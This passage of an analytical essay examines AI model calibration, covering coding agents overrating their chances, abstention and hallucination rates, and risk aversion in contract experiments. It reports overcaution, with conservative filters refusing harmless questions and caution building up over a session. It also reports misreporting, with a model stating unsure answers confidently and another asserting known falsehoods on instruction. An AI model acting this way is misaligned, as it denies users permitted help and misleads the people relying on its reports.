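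The researchers also tested whether models overrate their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own code and 51% for Gemini's, which the researchers interpret as self-preference. But Gemini's average estimate was 72% for its own code and 91% for GPT's. Both models therefore rated GPT's code about 20 points higher, and a difference in quality could explain this, since GPT was the more successful agent overall. The estimates were too high even for code that another model had written.

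### Short tasks and long ones

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence in a wider range of models. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted them separately. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the other families showed no such trend.

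A model's overconfidence can shrink just because it solves more tasks. AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge. It also seemed to improve across the Claude models, although most of them still scored below several GPT and Llama models.

Barkan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 499 longer programming tasks, in which they asked the working agent for a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also used different forecasters. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent that read the first one's record. Asking both kinds of forecaster about the same work would show whether the choice of forecaster matters.

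Models that reason before answering made no better forecasts on these tasks than the other models did, and sometimes made worse ones. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better.

### Wrong answers and abstention in current models

Newer models have been tested more on factual questions than on forecasts of their own success. One of the main tests, AA-Omniscience from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), lets models decline to answer. Its index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October 2026 with a score of 48. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined.

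A model can do well on the index but have a high hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the index and on accuracy, but 15th at avoiding hallucinations. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 24 wrong, and declines 16, while another gets 40 right and 9 wrong, and declines 51. The first has the higher index (36 versus 31), but its hallucination rate is 60%, compared with 15% for the second. A high hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that a model guesses too often for the penalty it faces. Whether it does depends on how often it is right when it is least sure.

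The lowest hallucination rates have fallen quickly. In the Stanford AI Index for 2026, the best of 25 models had a rate of about 22%. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 4.2% on the same benchmark in November 2026, the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. That figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, although Voss presents it as a share of all questions. If Carbon got exactly 45% right, it got about 2% wrong and declined about 53%, so roughly 95% of the answers it gave were correct.

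Carbon may be abstaining too often. In its broader index of model capability, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. For a model with these results, replacing one abstention per 100 questions with a right answer would raise the index score by about 0.096 points, while replacing it with a wrong answer would lower the score by about 0.091. Answering would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above about 49%. Carbon may be declining many questions that it would probably get right, or it may know most answers either very well or not at all. Forcing it to answer the questions it declined would show which is true.

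According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, explains that this score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. If Mythos 5.1 otherwise answered as Mythos 5 did, it got just under half of the extra questions right. That is almost exactly the 50% threshold above which answering raises the score on average, so answering more often barely changed the score.

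#### Confident wording and uncertain beliefs

Some overconfidence in released models seems to be in what they write rather than in what they represent internally. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. If Anthropic is right that the model was unsure, the model misreported its confidence but did not have a distorted belief. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew was false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low.

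Other errors look more like mistaken judgments. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 for research. The model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work, and Anthropic calls it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Anthropic is using "calibrated" in a looser sense here, because the conclusion isn't based on comparing stated probabilities with frequencies.

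#### Before and after post-training

Developers can narrow down the cause of a bias by comparing a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OpenAI's 2023 comparison for GPT-4, the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after post-training. Because post-training combines several kinds of reward and example, the comparison links the change to that stage but not to a particular reward. Damani and colleagues tested one possible cause in controlled experiments. They rewarded only correct answers and found that calibration worsened on unfamiliar questions.

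### Blocking harmless questions

Excess caution is easiest to see when a system refuses a harmless request. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. But before any prompt reached the model, separate classifiers screened it for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. If they flagged a prompt, a weaker model answered it or the user got a refusal. Such a refusal is not evidence about Fable 5's own beliefs, because the model never received the question.

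When Anthropic released Fable 5, it acknowledged that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate of mistaken refusals may be lower, since some of those sessions may have been dangerous.

Even so, most of the blocked sessions could be harmless even if the filter's risk estimates are accurate. If 10 of 10,000 sessions are malicious, a filter that blocks 9 of them and 400 harmless ones blocks about 4% of all sessions, and 98% of the blocked sessions are harmless. The filter is still worth using if a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless block.

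In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic announces a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives". If the updated filter still catches as many dangerous requests, the old one made avoidable errors that lopsided costs alone can't justify. If it catches fewer, Anthropic may simply have raised the threshold for flagging a request.

Some caution may arise in the model itself. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns specific to that model. If this caution grows during a session, a fixed bias from training can't fully explain it, because such a bias would be present from the start and the model's parameters do not change during use.

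### Risk aversion

Caution can also appear in choices about money. In their remaining experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts. A model earned $1 for solving a programming task, lost $1 for failing, and earned nothing for declining, so the decision threshold was 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving the next one, and showed it the results of its earlier contracts. They ran 512 series.

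On average, every model continued to forecast a success rate above 50%, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as a sign of strong risk aversion. They found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities.

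A model's cautious choices can come from an aversion to losses or from a sensible correction to an inflated forecast. Suppose a model accepts a contract only when it states at least a 70% chance of success. It might treat the loss of a dollar as 7/3, or about 2.3, times as important as the gain of one. Or it might value gains and losses equally but have learned that its stated probabilities are too high. If a stated 70% corresponds to an actual chance of 50%, then 70% is the correct cut-off.

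The choice of tasks could also create some of the overconfidence on the first contract. A model that usually solves 65% of such tasks would have no reason to predict only 50%. Later contracts are better evidence about calibration, because by then the model has received its earlier results.

Lotteries separate preferences from beliefs more clearly than investments do, because the prompt can state the odds. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models tended to be risk-averse. Nobody knows the true odds of an investment, so a model that keeps too much money in cash might dislike losses or might expect poor returns. Researchers would also need to ask for its forecast to tell which.

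None of this shows that alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, causes risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues tested finished models, which could also have learned caution from human writing. A better test would give the same lotteries to one model before and after alignment training. To test whether lopsided costs caused any change, the developer would also have to train versions with different penalties for harmful answers.

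### Several causes for the same bias

Training that penalizes one kind of error more than another could make coding agents overestimate their chances of success. If an agent is rewarded only for finishing tasks, it loses reward by giving up on a solvable task but may lose nothing by attempting an impossible one. But such an agent could correctly believe it has a 5% chance of success and still keep trying.

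In the fixed-threshold argument, the believed odds are the true odds multiplied by the cost ratio. Dividing a model's forecast odds by the true odds therefore gives a rough check on whether costs have shifted its forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex before the work, the forecast odds are 70/30 and the true odds are 35/65, which gives a plausible cost ratio of about 4.3. But the same calculation gives about 350 for Gemini 3 Pro before the work. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gives 4.8 before the work, 0.6 three-quarters of the way through and 4.2 afterwards. These figures are crude because they use average forecasts, but the costs used in training did not change between questions, so a fixed shift cannot explain all of Claude's answers.

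Rewards that ignore confidence are a simpler explanation, because forecasts can then rise as a side effect of learning the task. Human raters could have a similar effect if they prefer confident answers or fail to notice errors in them. That would be a lopsided cost, but it would apply to the statement rather than the belief behind it. Imitation could also contribute. Programmers usually publish a code change when they think it works, so a model trained on their descriptions may learn the same assured tone.

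Lack of forecasting skill explains why the forecasts barely distinguish successes from failures, but not why they are too high. An unskilled forecaster that knew the overall success rate would state 35% every time. But the agents may not know that rate, because test designers look for tasks that current models often fail. An agent that solves 70% of ordinary tasks might reasonably state 70% for the tasks in these tests too.

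Testing agents on easier tasks would help to separate this explanation from a shift caused by costs. On tasks that agents solve 90% of the time, an agent that always states 70% would be underconfident, while one that multiplies its odds by 4.3 would state about 97%. In the training experiments by Tan and colleagues, one model was underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones, which fits misjudged difficulty better than a uniform shift. But raters who prefer confidence and imitation of confident writing could each raise forecasts on both easy and hard tasks, so this test would not separate all the causes.

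The same problem affects abstention and refusal. Claude Fable 5 may have guessed more than other models because its training penalised wrong answers lightly, because its raters disliked "I don't know", or because its estimates of its own knowledge were poor. Gemini 4 Carbon may decline so often because its training penalised wrong answers heavily or because it accurately identifies the questions it can't answer. The great harm of assisting an attack can easily explain refusals of harmless questions, whereas rewards that favour confident answers cannot. But a separate filter with a low threshold can produce those refusals without any false belief in the model.

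Looking at more released models would not solve this, because developers change many things between versions. Mythos 5.1 could abstain less than Mythos 5 because of a smaller penalty for errors, different training data or different examples of good answers. Even if Anthropic disclosed that it had halved the penalty, the other changes could still explain the difference. The model's answers also wouldn't show whether the penalty had changed its estimate of how likely it was to be right or only how sure it had to be before answering, as in the missed emergencies that Yamin and colleagues studied.
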